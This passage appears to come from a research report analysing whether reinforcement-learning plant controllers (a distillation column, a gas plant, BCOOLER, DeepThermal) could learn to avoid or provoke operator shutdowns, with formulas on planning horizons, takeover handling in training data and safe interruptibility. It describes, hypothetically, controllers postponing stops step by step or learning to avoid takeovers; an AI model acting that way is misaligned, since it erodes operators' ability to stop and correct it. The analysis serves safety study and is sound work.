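In October 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced a larger use of the same algorithm, at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents control the plant's acid gas removal unit, which washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse. These agents are trained controllers like the one at Yokkaichi and don't involve language models, although Gopalakrishnan calls the project "agentic AI".

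The companies trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core process. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. These results were initial, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Yokogawa says it connected the agents to the plant's existing DCS to use the plant's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact". By either account, the agents were added beneath protections that engineers had already installed, much as on the column. Neither account lists the signals the agents can write to or explains what takes over from them.

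Fadhili also raises the possibility of operators stopping one of several agents and leaving the others running. The remaining agents would then be controlling a process that behaves differently from the one they trained on, unless the simulator included such partial stops. They could perform worse as a result, which gives operators a practical reason to hesitate before stopping any one agent.

### The column controller and the five conditions

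The published design counts most strongly against the shutdown argument on REACH, the ability to affect the stop. The AI at Yokkaichi has two outputs, both valve settings, and rule-based limits restrict how it can use them. In the arrangement that Donepudi and colleagues describe, the trained model runs on a separate station and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a standard interface for industrial software. The 2022 field test also used an OPC link. None of the accounts mentions an output that changes the operators' screens, switches the DCS between manual and automatic, or alters the AI's own program.

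Knowing which DCS values the OPC link has permission to change and where the stop command acts would settle the matter, but the companies have published neither. The link needs to change only two values but may have access to many more. A stop made in the DCS should work even if the AI station froze, but one that depends on the station's own software might not.

The controller can also indirectly affect how likely operators are to stop it. The phone calls during the 35-day run show that its valve moves made operators think about stopping it, and more familiar-looking moves would presumably have led to fewer calls. As far as the published design shows, the controller cannot block a stop once an operator has made one.

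To exploit this, the policy would need some sign that a stop was coming, as the REPRESENTATION condition requires. Its inputs are process measurements and, according to Gopalakrishnan, the outdoor temperature. No account mentions an input for the operators, their phone calls or the AI's own on/off status. The closest thing to a warning is probably the level itself. Staff say the model works within a band of plus or minus 5% around the target level, and an operator might well become concerned as the level neared the edge. But the policy's ordinary control objective already favors bringing the level back. An engineer watching the valves could not tell avoidance of a stop from ordinary level control, and in this instance the same valve move would be right for the plant either way.

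The companies' figures suggest that the controller has a STAKE in staying on. If the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control for the same job, returning to manual control raises steam use by two-thirds. The controller's reward would fall if it still counted steam after the handover, and would fall further if it ended there. The stake grows with the controller's advantage over its fallback, so a successful project strengthens this part of the argument. Outsiders can't calculate the size of the stake here without the reward formula.

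Without the discount factor, we also can't tell whether the HORIZON condition is met. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, which suggests that the level and the steam use would start to change within minutes of a handover. A controller would therefore not need to look far ahead for a stop to affect its expected reward.

The last condition, SELECTION, is that training rewarded something that made stops rarer. The public accounts describe a simulator of the column's physical behaviour and do not mention simulated takeovers. If there were none, the algorithm could not have learned in training that a valve move could prevent one. The stake would also have no effect on the finished policy, because its value estimates would never have included the loss from a takeover.

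Engineers also selected policies in a second way, however. They asked whether veteran operators were satisfied, had operators review the AI's recommendations for six months, and retrained models whose behaviour they could not explain. This favours policies that operators are willing to leave running. Those will almost always be policies that control the column well, since operators can see the level and the laboratory can test the product. But the selection could also favour a policy that only looks sensible where nobody is measuring. This effect is probably small with two valves and would grow with the number of things a controller does out of the operators' sight.

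If the AI still learns on the live column, real takeovers could enter its training data, and engineers would have to check how it counted them. A fixed policy seems much more likely. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning", but their diagram shows Yokogawa training the model before installing it, and they say it resumed work after a shutdown without retraining. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* describes a commercial package that also creates the model on a simulator before the customer installs it.

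On the public evidence, the shutdown argument does not hold for this controller. A stop would probably reduce its reward, but it has no known way to block a stop, no known input that represents one and no known training in avoiding one.

### What years without trouble can show

A sceptic could reply, correctly as a point about evidence, that four years without resistance prove very little, because a controller that has no means of resisting a stop will never be seen to resist. Suppose one controller was rewarded in training for avoiding stops and another was not. If neither can influence a stop, both will produce the same record. That record is equally probable on either hypothesis (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change anyone's mind about which of the two is installed.

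The record is also limited because it includes so few reported stops. No operator took over during the 35-day run, so nobody tested a takeover under closed-loop control. Sakura's account of the later years gives no count of stops and does not describe how any handover went. If operators had stopped the AI 50 times and regained the valves every time, a standard calculation would put the failure rate below about 6% per stop, with 95% confidence. Without any stops, the calculation gives no limit, however many years the AI runs. The maintenance shutdowns add little evidence, since the plant schedules them and the AI is unlikely to be able to postpone one by moving valves.

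But the objection does not make the column less safe to stop. ENEOS Materials needs to know whether its operators can take back control of the valves. That depends on the access rights and on where the stop acts, which engineers can inspect and test in an afternoon. It also makes little sense to ask what this policy would do if it had the means to resist, because it only converts readings into two valve settings. Giving it a third output would require new training, which would produce a different controller.

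The objection does succeed against anyone who cites Yokkaichi as evidence about controllers with wider access. The column produced butadiene steadily for four years, but its controller could not edit control settings or message the operators, so that record is no evidence of how a system with those abilities would behave.

The years of operation do count against one kind of avoidance, in which a controller disturbs the process to delay a handover. The tank controller in the earlier example could do this by swinging the level out of its band. A column controller with the same habit would leave traces, such as level excursions, off-specification product or wasted steam, and the companies report the opposite. A less disruptive habit could escape notice, such as holding the level slightly away from the most efficient point because operators feel more comfortable there. Engineers could detect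 it in the plant's DCS history by comparing the valve moves before each stop with moves made under similar conditions when nobody intervened.

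## A building-cooling controller with a short planning horizon

BCOOLER, a reinforcement-learning controller for the cooling systems of large buildings, planned 15 minutes ahead. During its trials, control returned to the building's ordinary rules every other day. The companies behind the Yokkaichi column have not published how far ahead their controller plans, and they report few occasions on which anyone stopped it.

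Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies built BCOOLER. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. BCOOLER's algorithm came from Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the work there began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings.

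BCOOLER ran chiller plants, which make the cold water that cools a building's air. Chillers take heat out of the water, and a second water loop carries the heat to cooling towers outdoors. Hand-written rules, known as a sequence of operations, normally determine which machines run and at what set points. These rules were BCOOLER's fallback control.

Every five minutes BCOOLER received 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It returned 12 values, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps to run. The reward for each step was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

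The controller compared possible settings by using ten neural networks to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, or three steps. It did not discount later steps, so the third counted as much as the first. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed look-ahead partly because facility managers understand it more easily than a discount factor. They also needed to predict the highest or lowest values of certain measurements, which is difficult for methods that build up a value one step at a time. The networks predicted these values for 24 measurements, each with a limit.

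The controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 fixed rules. It discarded any combination predicted to break one of the 24 limits, with a safety margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of steps, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to gather new data. The networks retrained every day on all the data collected so far.

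A fifteen-minute planning horizon was enough for BCOOLER because the engineers did not let it make decisions that needed a longer one. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules determined how many chillers ran. BCOOLER also did not control the order in which chillers were rotated, which would have required planning weeks ahead.

### Two trials with regular stops

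The two trials, one at a university and the other at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, each lasted three months. BCOOLER and the rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, because the effects of the previous controller's settings carry over. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

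Alternating daily for three months implies about 45 planned stops of the controller at each site. The paper does not describe how individual handovers went, but the design at least made stopping routine. The rules could run the whole plant, and nobody had to relearn a manual task.

An operator had to flip a switch in the building management system before the plant would accept BCOOLER's settings. Both Trane and the developers could disable BCOOLER at any time. The system also disengaged BCOOLER automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable settings. After a manual stop, only Trane could switch it back on.

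BCOOLER had no output that moved this switch or changed the schedule, but it could affect the automatic stops because they depended on measurements that it controlled. It also predicted those measurements, so it came closer than the column controller to meeting the REPRESENTATION condition, that a system can tell when a stop is coming. Its designers wanted it to avoid these stops, because avoiding them meant keeping the building within its limits.

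That holds only if the sensors are accurate. In one case Luo and colleagues describe, the water supply had a limit of 45°F (about 7°C), and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F. If the supply sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm and the automatic stop would not have triggered. BCOOLER made this adjustment only to save energy, but it would also prevent a stop.

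### What followed BCOOLER

BCOOLER is now a historical case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classes it as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun offering a similar service to cloud customers. Rawat does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller learns this way.

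Trane Technologies bought BrainBox AI, another developer of autonomous building controls, in January 2025. BrainBox's laboratory developed the AI Control software that Trane now builds into its control systems. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that BrainBox's system cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, with a rollout planned across more than 30 sites.

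Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account of Google's system, now runs a start-up called Phaidra. GeekWire reports that Phaidra is working with the chip maker Nvidia on data centres. The company describes its products as agents that use both reinforcement learning and language models for tasks such as managing liquid cooling. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings suppliers report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

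### How the horizon limits the gain from blocking a stop

The gain from blocking a stop, which has to exceed the cost of blocking it, depends on how long the stop lasts and how far ahead the system counts. Suppose each step under the AI is worth *b* more than a step under fallback control, the stop would begin now, and it would last *L* steps. With discount factor γ, the gain from preventing it is

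G = b + bγ + bγ² + … + bγ^(L−1)

Multiplying every term by γ and subtracting the result from the original leaves G − γG = b − bγ^L, so

G = b(1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

As the stop gets longer, this gain approaches a limit of b/(1 − γ). With a fixed look-ahead of *H* steps and no discounting, as in BCOOLER, the gain is *b* times the smaller of *L* and *H*. Both formulas ignore any effects of the stop that last after the AI is back in control.

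With five-minute steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, or 50 minutes. The table shows the gain from preventing stops of different lengths.

| Length of stop | BCOOLER's 3-step look-ahead | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (2 steps) | 2b | 1.9b | 1.99b | 2b |
| 1 hour (12 steps) | 3b | 7.2b | 11.4b | 12b |
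| 1 day (288 steps) | 3b | 10b | 94.5b | 288b |
| 1 week (2,016 steps) | 3b | 10b | 100b | 2,016b |

Suppose a plant draws 500 kW under the rules and 450 kW under the AI, so *b* is 50 kW for five minutes, or about 4.2 kWh. Suppose also that the AI could postpone a stop by an hour with a manoeuvre that immediately used 20 kWh of extra energy. With BCOOLER's look-ahead, the gain from postponing the stop is only 12.5 kWh, which is less than the manoeuvre uses. The gain exceeds 20 kWh with longer look-aheads, at about 30 kWh for γ = 0.9 and about 47 kWh for γ = 0.99.

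The horizon matters even more when the stop is further in the future. At γ = 0.99, a loss one day (288 steps) away keeps 0.99^288, or about 5.5%, of its weight, so preventing a day-long stop that starts tomorrow is worth 5.2b, compared with 94.5b if the stop starts now. At γ = 0.9, a loss one day away keeps less than one ten-trillionth of its weight. Under BCOOLER's look-ahead its weight is zero, so even a preparation with no drawbacks would score no better against tomorrow's stop than doing nothing.

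The protection is much weaker once the stop is due. If blocking has no downside, a gain of 3b is enough, because a program that picks the highest-scoring action will choose to block however small the margin. BCOOLER's penalty for uncertainty would help a little, since a rarely tried blocking action would need a margin larger than the spread in the networks' predictions for it.

A short horizon also does little to keep a controller from postponing a stop one step at a time. In the invented plant, suppose that using an extra 1 kWh now always delays the stop by five minutes, which saves 4.2 kWh in the next step. Any controller that gives the next step nearly full weight would gain from this trade, and would gain from it again five minutes later. A controller with BCOOLER's look-ahead could therefore hold off a stop all day without planning more than 15 minutes ahead. Its short horizon would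 only rule out delays that use a lot of energy up front.

This makes REACH, the ability to affect the stop, more important than the planning horizon when a stop is about to happen. BCOOLER had a small incentive to avoid a planned or manual stop but no known way to block one. Designers who shorten a controller's horizon for safety would still need to keep the stop out of its control.

### Training examples that cross a handover

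BCOOLER's look-ahead also determines which training examples a stop can affect. Each example pairs the settings at one step with the average power over the following 15 minutes. For the last two steps before a handover, the plant runs under the rules for part of that time. In the invented plant, the last step's average would be 483 kW instead of 450 kW, because two of its three five-minute periods ran under the rules.

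Luo and colleagues say they trained only on BCOOLER's own data, but don't say how they treated these examples. If the average included power used while the rules were in control, the last settings before a handover would look about 7% worse than the same settings at other times. For a scheduled handover, this would mostly add noise, because the handover would happen regardless of what BCOOLER did.

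An automatic stop is different because BCOOLER's settings can cause it. If those settings broke a limit, the rules would take over, and training would count the extra power the rules used against the settings. BCOOLER could then learn to avoid stops because they use more energy, as well as learning to avoid breaking limits. This would satisfy the SELECTION condition, which requires that training rewarded avoiding stops, but only for stops within the next 15 minutes.

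If the engineers instead ended the average at the handover, the effect would disappear, because 450 kW for five minutes is still an average of 450 kW. This fix works only because BCOOLER predicted an average. If it had predicted total energy, ending the count at the handover would have recorded 37.5 kWh for the last step instead of 112.5 kWh. Stops would then have appeared to save energy, and training would have favoured settings that led to them. Dropping the overlapping examples would keep the rules' energy use out of the estimates.

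The 24 predicted measurements raise a similar problem. If the water was warmest ten minutes after a handover, the training data could link BCOOLER's last settings to a temperature that the rules caused. Only two of the 288 examples from each day of AI control overlap a handover, so the overall effect is probably small. It could matter more for settings that BCOOLER rarely used and that were often followed by a stop, because overlapping examples would make up much of the data on them.

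### Can retraining reward effects beyond the horizon?

A controller that plans only a short way ahead might still act far-sightedly if another part of the training process rewards long-run results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will receive later. A news recommender, for example, might raise its accuracy by changing its readers until their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to do this is hidden if it doesn't affect what the recommender learns, perhaps because training counts only the next click. A change to the training process can then reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

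Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The agent learned with γ = 0, so it should ignore the next round and defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

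The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations now often cooperated. Each learner still counted only the present round, but those that happened to cooperate got better results over time, so the selection step copied them more often.

They also found a failure without any outer selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, again with γ = 0, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent could not observe its previous move and usually repeated it. Its data therefore contained many rounds in which cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0 points, and many in which defection followed defection and lost half a point. Cooperation looked better than it was because it tended to follow a cooperative move that had already improved the agent's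 position.

BCOOLER's daily retraining did not in itself add an outer round of selection. The new networks learned from the same 15-minute averages as the old ones. Luo and colleagues decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by checking that its predictions responded to changed settings as engineers expected, and they did not select models by their energy use over several weeks. A supplier with dozens of buildings could easily add such selection by running different models and keeping those with the lowest bills or the fewest interruptions. This would resemble population-based training, and it could favour models that avoided stops even if each one still planned only 15 minutes ahead.

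The Q-learning failure is more relevant to BCOOLER as its engineers ran it, because BCOOLER also learned from its own behaviour. Suppose it regularly overcooled a building slightly, so that the walls and floors stayed cold and later cooling took less energy. If no sensor measured this stored cold, the data would show overcooling together with low energy use, and the networks might learn to associate the present setting with savings that settings hours earlier had caused. This is less likely than in the experiment, because BCOOLER had 50 readings and the experiment's agent observed nothing. BCOOLER's occasional exploration also helped to separate the effects of present and past settings. But the engineers had selected the 50 readings from 176, and their selection may have missed some slow effects.

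Stops could also affect the training data, because BCOOLER produced none while it was disengaged. Conditions in which it stayed on would therefore contribute more examples, so the networks would disagree less about them and the uncertainty penalty would be smaller. Over many retrainings, this could slightly favour settings that kept BCOOLER running, even though its reward had no term for staying on. Nobody has reported such an effect in BCOOLER, but three-month trials may have been too short to reveal one.

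Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among several copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the later benefit of each action. It greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Buildings would be even harder, because no two have the same equipment, weather and occupants.

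### Controllers that count weeks

Suppliers have commercial reasons to make controllers look further ahead than BCOOLER did. Trane Technologies (2026) has announced a predictive system that can cool a building before electricity prices peak and then run as little as possible while they are high. Trane reports energy savings of up to 19% in early tests, with field trials still to come. Cooling in advance makes sense only if the controller counts the later saving. If fallback control would waste that saving, stopping the controller in the early afternoon would cause a loss that a controller looking only 15 minutes ahead would not count. Like any model predictive controller, though, the system could find a way to prevent a stop only if its model included a way to do so.

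A controller's planning horizon depends on the length of its steps as much as on its discount factor. Rawat describes DeepStock, a reinforcement-learning system that orders stock for the online retailer Alibaba in daily steps, with a discount factor just below one. If that factor were 0.99, the horizon would be about 100 days, whereas with five-minute steps it would be about eight hours. The discounted loss from a week-long stop beginning now would be about 97% of the undiscounted loss. BCOOLER's calculation would include only three of that week's 2,016 steps, or 0.15%. Anyone comparing discount factors across plants would first have to convert them into horizons in hours.

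Alibaba retrains DeepStock about every six weeks, and each policy's planning period ends at the next retraining. Its objective therefore covers results over those weeks but none after the policy is replaced. This removes a reason for the policy to influence its successor's performance, but stopping it before the period ends would still lower its score on the objective.

Some controllers have no fixed endpoint. Researchers often judge stock-control policies by their long-run average cost per period, and engineers could judge a plant controller by its long-run average performance in the same way. A single stop of any finite length then does not change the average, because the loss is spread over an unlimited future. A permanent replacement that performs worse by *b* per step lowers the average by the full *b*, even if it happens years from now. Regular stops also lower the average, by half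 of *b* if the AI is off every other day, as in the BCOOLER trials.

Algorithms for long-run averages usually also compare the total difference between policies with the same average, and in that comparison a single stop counts as a loss of b × L. Such a controller could therefore have a reason to use energy today to prevent a replacement planned for next year, a reason BCOOLER's objective could never provide. A language-model agent told to reduce a plant's costs over the coming year might also plan that far ahead.

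## A power-plant controller trained on operators' records

The distillation controller at Yokkaichi learned in a simulator, apparently one without simulated operators, so it could not have learned about operators taking over during training. DeepThermal, which recommends settings for coal-fired power stations, learned from records of operators at work. Such records can include moments when someone switched an earlier automated system to manual. Depending on how engineers prepare the records, a controller trained on them could learn to avoid takeovers, or even to provoke them, without anyone intending it.

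Zhan, Xu and colleagues developed the system at the Chinese company JD Technology, installed it at four large power stations, and describe it in *DeepThermal* (2021). A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air through 20 to 48 injection points, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%, but another half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year. To achieve that, operators have to adjust 70 to 100 valves, baffles and other controls together, which they mostly do from experience.

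### Learning without touching the boiler

Zhan and colleagues could not let a learning program experiment on a running boiler, and they considered the process too complex, and too poorly measured in its hottest parts, for an accurate hand-built simulator. So they used offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data. Bloor and colleagues give similar reasons for using it in chemical plants, where experiments can be expensive or dangerous.

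The data covered one to two years of operation at each unit. Recording every 20 or 30 seconds typically gave one to two million records. Engineers condensed the readings of more than 800 sensors into 100 to 170 inputs, and about 100 controls into 30 to 50 settings.

Offline learning is prone to a problem called distributional shift. *HOFLON* (2025), which applies offline learning to plant start-ups and changes of product grade, describes it as the difficulty of estimating the value of combinations that never occurred in the data. If no operator ever ran a furnace at high load with very little air, the records cannot show that this is a bad idea. An algorithm that looks for the settings with the highest estimated value may then choose this combination because its estimate is too high.

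DeepThermal's training begins with a neural network that learns from the records to act as a simulator. Zhan and colleagues built the order of the process into it: the network predicts conditions in the coal mills, uses them to predict the furnace, and uses the furnace to predict the steam. Its typical error was less than half that of a standard network for such data. The policy then trains on a mixture of real records and simulated ones, with the reward

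r = 0.8 × efficiency + 0.2 × emissions score

where the emissions score rises as the unit produces less nitrogen oxide. Efficiency has the larger weight because it is the main concern of many power plants.

Breaking a limit on load, furnace pressure or temperature adds to a cost that is separate from the reward. The policy must keep the expected total cost, with later costs discounted, below a threshold. During training, a multiplier sets how much reward the policy must give up to avoid a unit of cost. The multiplier rises while the expected total is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

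*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classifies this technique, Lagrangian relaxation, as one that encourages a controller to respect limits but cannot guarantee that it will. A threshold on a total also allows brief violations, so the boiler still needs its interlocks and trips.

Two further steps deal with the simulator's mistakes. Training first adds small random errors to the inputs of each simulated step and discards the step if the prediction changes too much. It then estimates how common that combination of readings and settings is in the real records. If the combination is rarer than a chosen threshold, the step stays in the training data with a reduced reward:

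r_reduced = r / (1 + κ × shortfall)

The shortfall is the distance below the threshold, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 5, the value Zhan and colleagues used in benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The policy can still depart from what operators did, but only for a larger predicted benefit. This formula works as a penalty only because DeepThermal's reward is always positive. Halving a negative reward would raise it, for example from −1 to −0.5, and make unfamiliar settings look better.

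### Operators applied the settings

At the power stations, DeepThermal displayed the current value of each control with its recommended value underneath, in red or yellow where the two differed substantially. Operators decided whether to make each change. An operator could therefore stop the AI by ignoring it, as operators could at Yokkaichi during the six months when the controller there only made recommendations.

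Zhan and colleagues report six tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to about two hours. In each test, combustion efficiency peaked 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. In the best test, at the Langfang station in July 2020, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% in about an hour, and nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%.

The system's developers made these before-and-after comparisons and reported the largest improvement during each test. They did not compare the results with a period in which operators tried to improve efficiency without the AI, so part of the gain could have come from the operators' extra attention. The tests show that operators could follow the recommendations for an hour or two while combustion improved. They give no evidence about how the policy would respond to operators taking control from it, because it never had control.

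A later system by the same lead author controls equipment directly. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a commercial data centre's records and let it set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21%, and they report no violation of safety or operating limits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) also includes an experiment at DIII-D, a fusion research facility of the US Department of Energy. When an AI controls equipment directly, operators can take over from it, and those takeovers can be included in the training data for its next version.

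### How a takeover becomes a training signal

Suppose engineers want to train a boiler controller on records of earlier automation. They split the records into episodes, each starting when operators switched the automation on and ending when someone took over. They then have to specify how the training software should treat the end of an episode.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two kinds of ending. After a termination no further reward is possible, so the value of everything that follows is zero. A truncation is an arbitrary cut, and the task could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the value that training should assign to the last step in each case:

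termination: r

truncation: r + γ V(x′)

As before, r is the reward for the step and V(x′) is the estimated value of the next state. If the boiler controller, like the tank controller, earns one point a step and γ is 0.99, endless normal operation is worth 100 points. With the boiler in the same condition, the last step before the takeover is worth 1 if the takeover is marked as a termination, and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it is marked as a truncation.

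If the controller instead loses a point at every step, for instance because its reward is minus the fuel it burns, the preference reverses:

| How the records mark the takeover | Value of the last step at +1 a step | Value of the last step at −1 a step |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1 | −1 |
| Truncation | 100 | −100 |

This affects which settings the controller chooses. Two air settings might work equally well, except that operators took over after one of them in a tenth of cases, perhaps because it makes the fans louder. If takeovers are treated as terminations and the reward is +1, the louder setting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 100, or 90.1 points, and the quieter one is worth 100, so the controller learns to avoid the setting that leads to takeovers. If the reward is −1, the values are −90.1 and −100, so the controller learns to prefer the louder one.

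Whether a reward is positive or negative can depend on a constant with no physical meaning. In the data-centre system, the reward is a fixed number minus penalties for fan speed, valve opening and high temperatures, and Zhan, Zhu and colleagues chose that number to keep the reward positive. If operation never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the controller's decisions. But if training data marked takeovers as terminations, the constant could determine whether the controller learned to avoid takeovers or to cause them.

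Some robots are also trained with negative rewards. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot receives 10 points for completing its task and loses 0.05 points at each step until then. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that never finished would have a discounted total of −5 points. If training treated a human takeover as the end of the episode, with no further penalties, a robot with little chance of success would score higher by making someone take over.

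Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a termination when the task itself has no time limit. They propose still counting future value whenever an episode ends for a reason outside the task, which would include an operator's takeover. With that correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps.

Marking the takeover correctly is not enough if engineers have deleted the manual period that followed, because the next row in the file may come from hours later, when the automation was back on. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on training software, points out that the value stored after a truncation belongs to the next episode and cannot replace the missing continuation. Training needs the actual readings at the moment of the takeover.

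DeepThermal's published algorithm avoids the false termination. It has no special case for the end of an episode, and for every record it adds the discounted value of the next state. It estimates that value using the setting the new policy would choose there, regardless of what the operator did. The algorithm therefore treats a switch from automatic to manual like any other pair of successive readings. Zhan and colleagues do not discuss how they handled gaps in the records or changes between automatic and manual, so their data preparation could still have introduced an effect that the algorithm itself does not produce.

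### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how an agent could learn while people repeatedly interrupted it, without learning to prevent or seek the interruptions. The difference between what the agent's policy would do next and what actually happened next is central to their well-known theoretical result.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. These interruptions give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its owners want it to fetch the boxes from outside and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

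Orseau and Armstrong represent an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. In state x, the policy that actually runs is

INT(π)(u | x) = θ I(x) π_INT(u | x) + (1 − θ I(x)) π(u | x)

where π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is what it does when interrupted, and I(x) is the chance that an interruption is triggered in that state. The factor θ keeps some interruptions from taking effect early in learning and rises towards 1. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the best possible policy for a future without interruptions. It learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so.

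Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. A similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. Both estimate action values Q(x, u), and they differ only in how they value the next step:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest value of Q in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of Q for the action that actually came next)

Suppose a step earns 1 point and brings the boiler to a state that is worth 100 points if the controller makes its best move and 80 if the operator takes over and makes a more cautious one. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the operator does take over. Q-learning calculates the step's value as 1 + 99, or 100 points. Sarsa calculates it as 1 + 79.2, or 80.2, so it learns to avoid settings that lead to takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong construct a small example in which the best course is worth 2 points without interruptions and at most 1.75 with frequent ones. An alternative that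 nobody interrupts is worth 1.8. Q-learning learns the best course, while Sarsa learns the alternative.

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When someone interrupts the agent, the modified version estimates the value of the next step using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one. They show that one version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, even though it is "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following. Researchers had suspected that only "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn about a different policy, would ignore interruptions. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those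 with the highest total reward learn to avoid interruptions, since an interruption lowers the total.

Langlois and Everitt also identify a drawback of ignoring interruptions. An algorithm that assumes its chosen actions will always be carried out cannot learn to avoid damaging its own equipment. A boiler controller like this might keep moving a baffle until it stuck, because it would estimate the value of its actions as if the baffle still moved freely.

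### Plant records and the limits of the proof

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Engineers training a boiler controller have a fixed file of records, with more than a hundred continuous readings in each row. They cannot try anything new, and most combinations of readings and settings never appear in the file. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even if the algorithm uses the same kind of update.

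Takeovers make the gaps in the data worse. If operators always switched to manual when the steam reached a certain temperature, the records don't show what would have happened had the automation kept running. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by ensuring that interruptions are never certain while the agent learns, but past operators had no reason to sometimes leave the automation running just to create future training data.

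The algorithm must then estimate what would have happened if automatic operation had continued, and offline methods are designed to keep such estimates low. In DeepThermal, a simulated step that continued automatic operation from the hot state would pair a state and an action rarely seen together in the records, so the algorithm would reduce its reward. This would also lower the estimated value of the settings that lead to the hot state. The policy could learn to avoid conditions in which operators used to take over, although the reward includes no term for takeovers.

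Avoiding conditions in which operators take over is usually sensible, because they tend to do so when something is going wrong. But operators also switch automation off because a shift prefers manual control or was never trained to use it. Training on the records would discourage the policy from entering those conditions too, at some loss of efficiency. A neural network could also avoid similar conditions, since it estimates the value of each state partly from states like it.

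Deleting the episodes that ended in takeovers would not solve the problem. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. If a low-air setting sometimes caused trouble that made operators step in, and engineers deleted those cases, the remaining records would include the setting only where it worked. A policy trained on them would use the setting more and cause more takeovers.

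These effects arise during training, so an operator's takeover can't change a policy once engineers have frozen it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore see the real difficulty as agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. DeepThermal comes close to this, though more slowly, because its designers intended to retrain it every few months on newly collected data. In a version that controlled the plant directly, operators' responses to one policy would become training data for the next.

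### Training that penalises takeovers

Under safe interruptibility, an agent should not learn from a human takeover. Robotics researchers often want it to, since a person who grabs the controls has usually noticed a mistake. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward entirely on these interventions. The step just before a person intervenes scores −1 and every other step scores 0, so the robot learns to minimise interventions.

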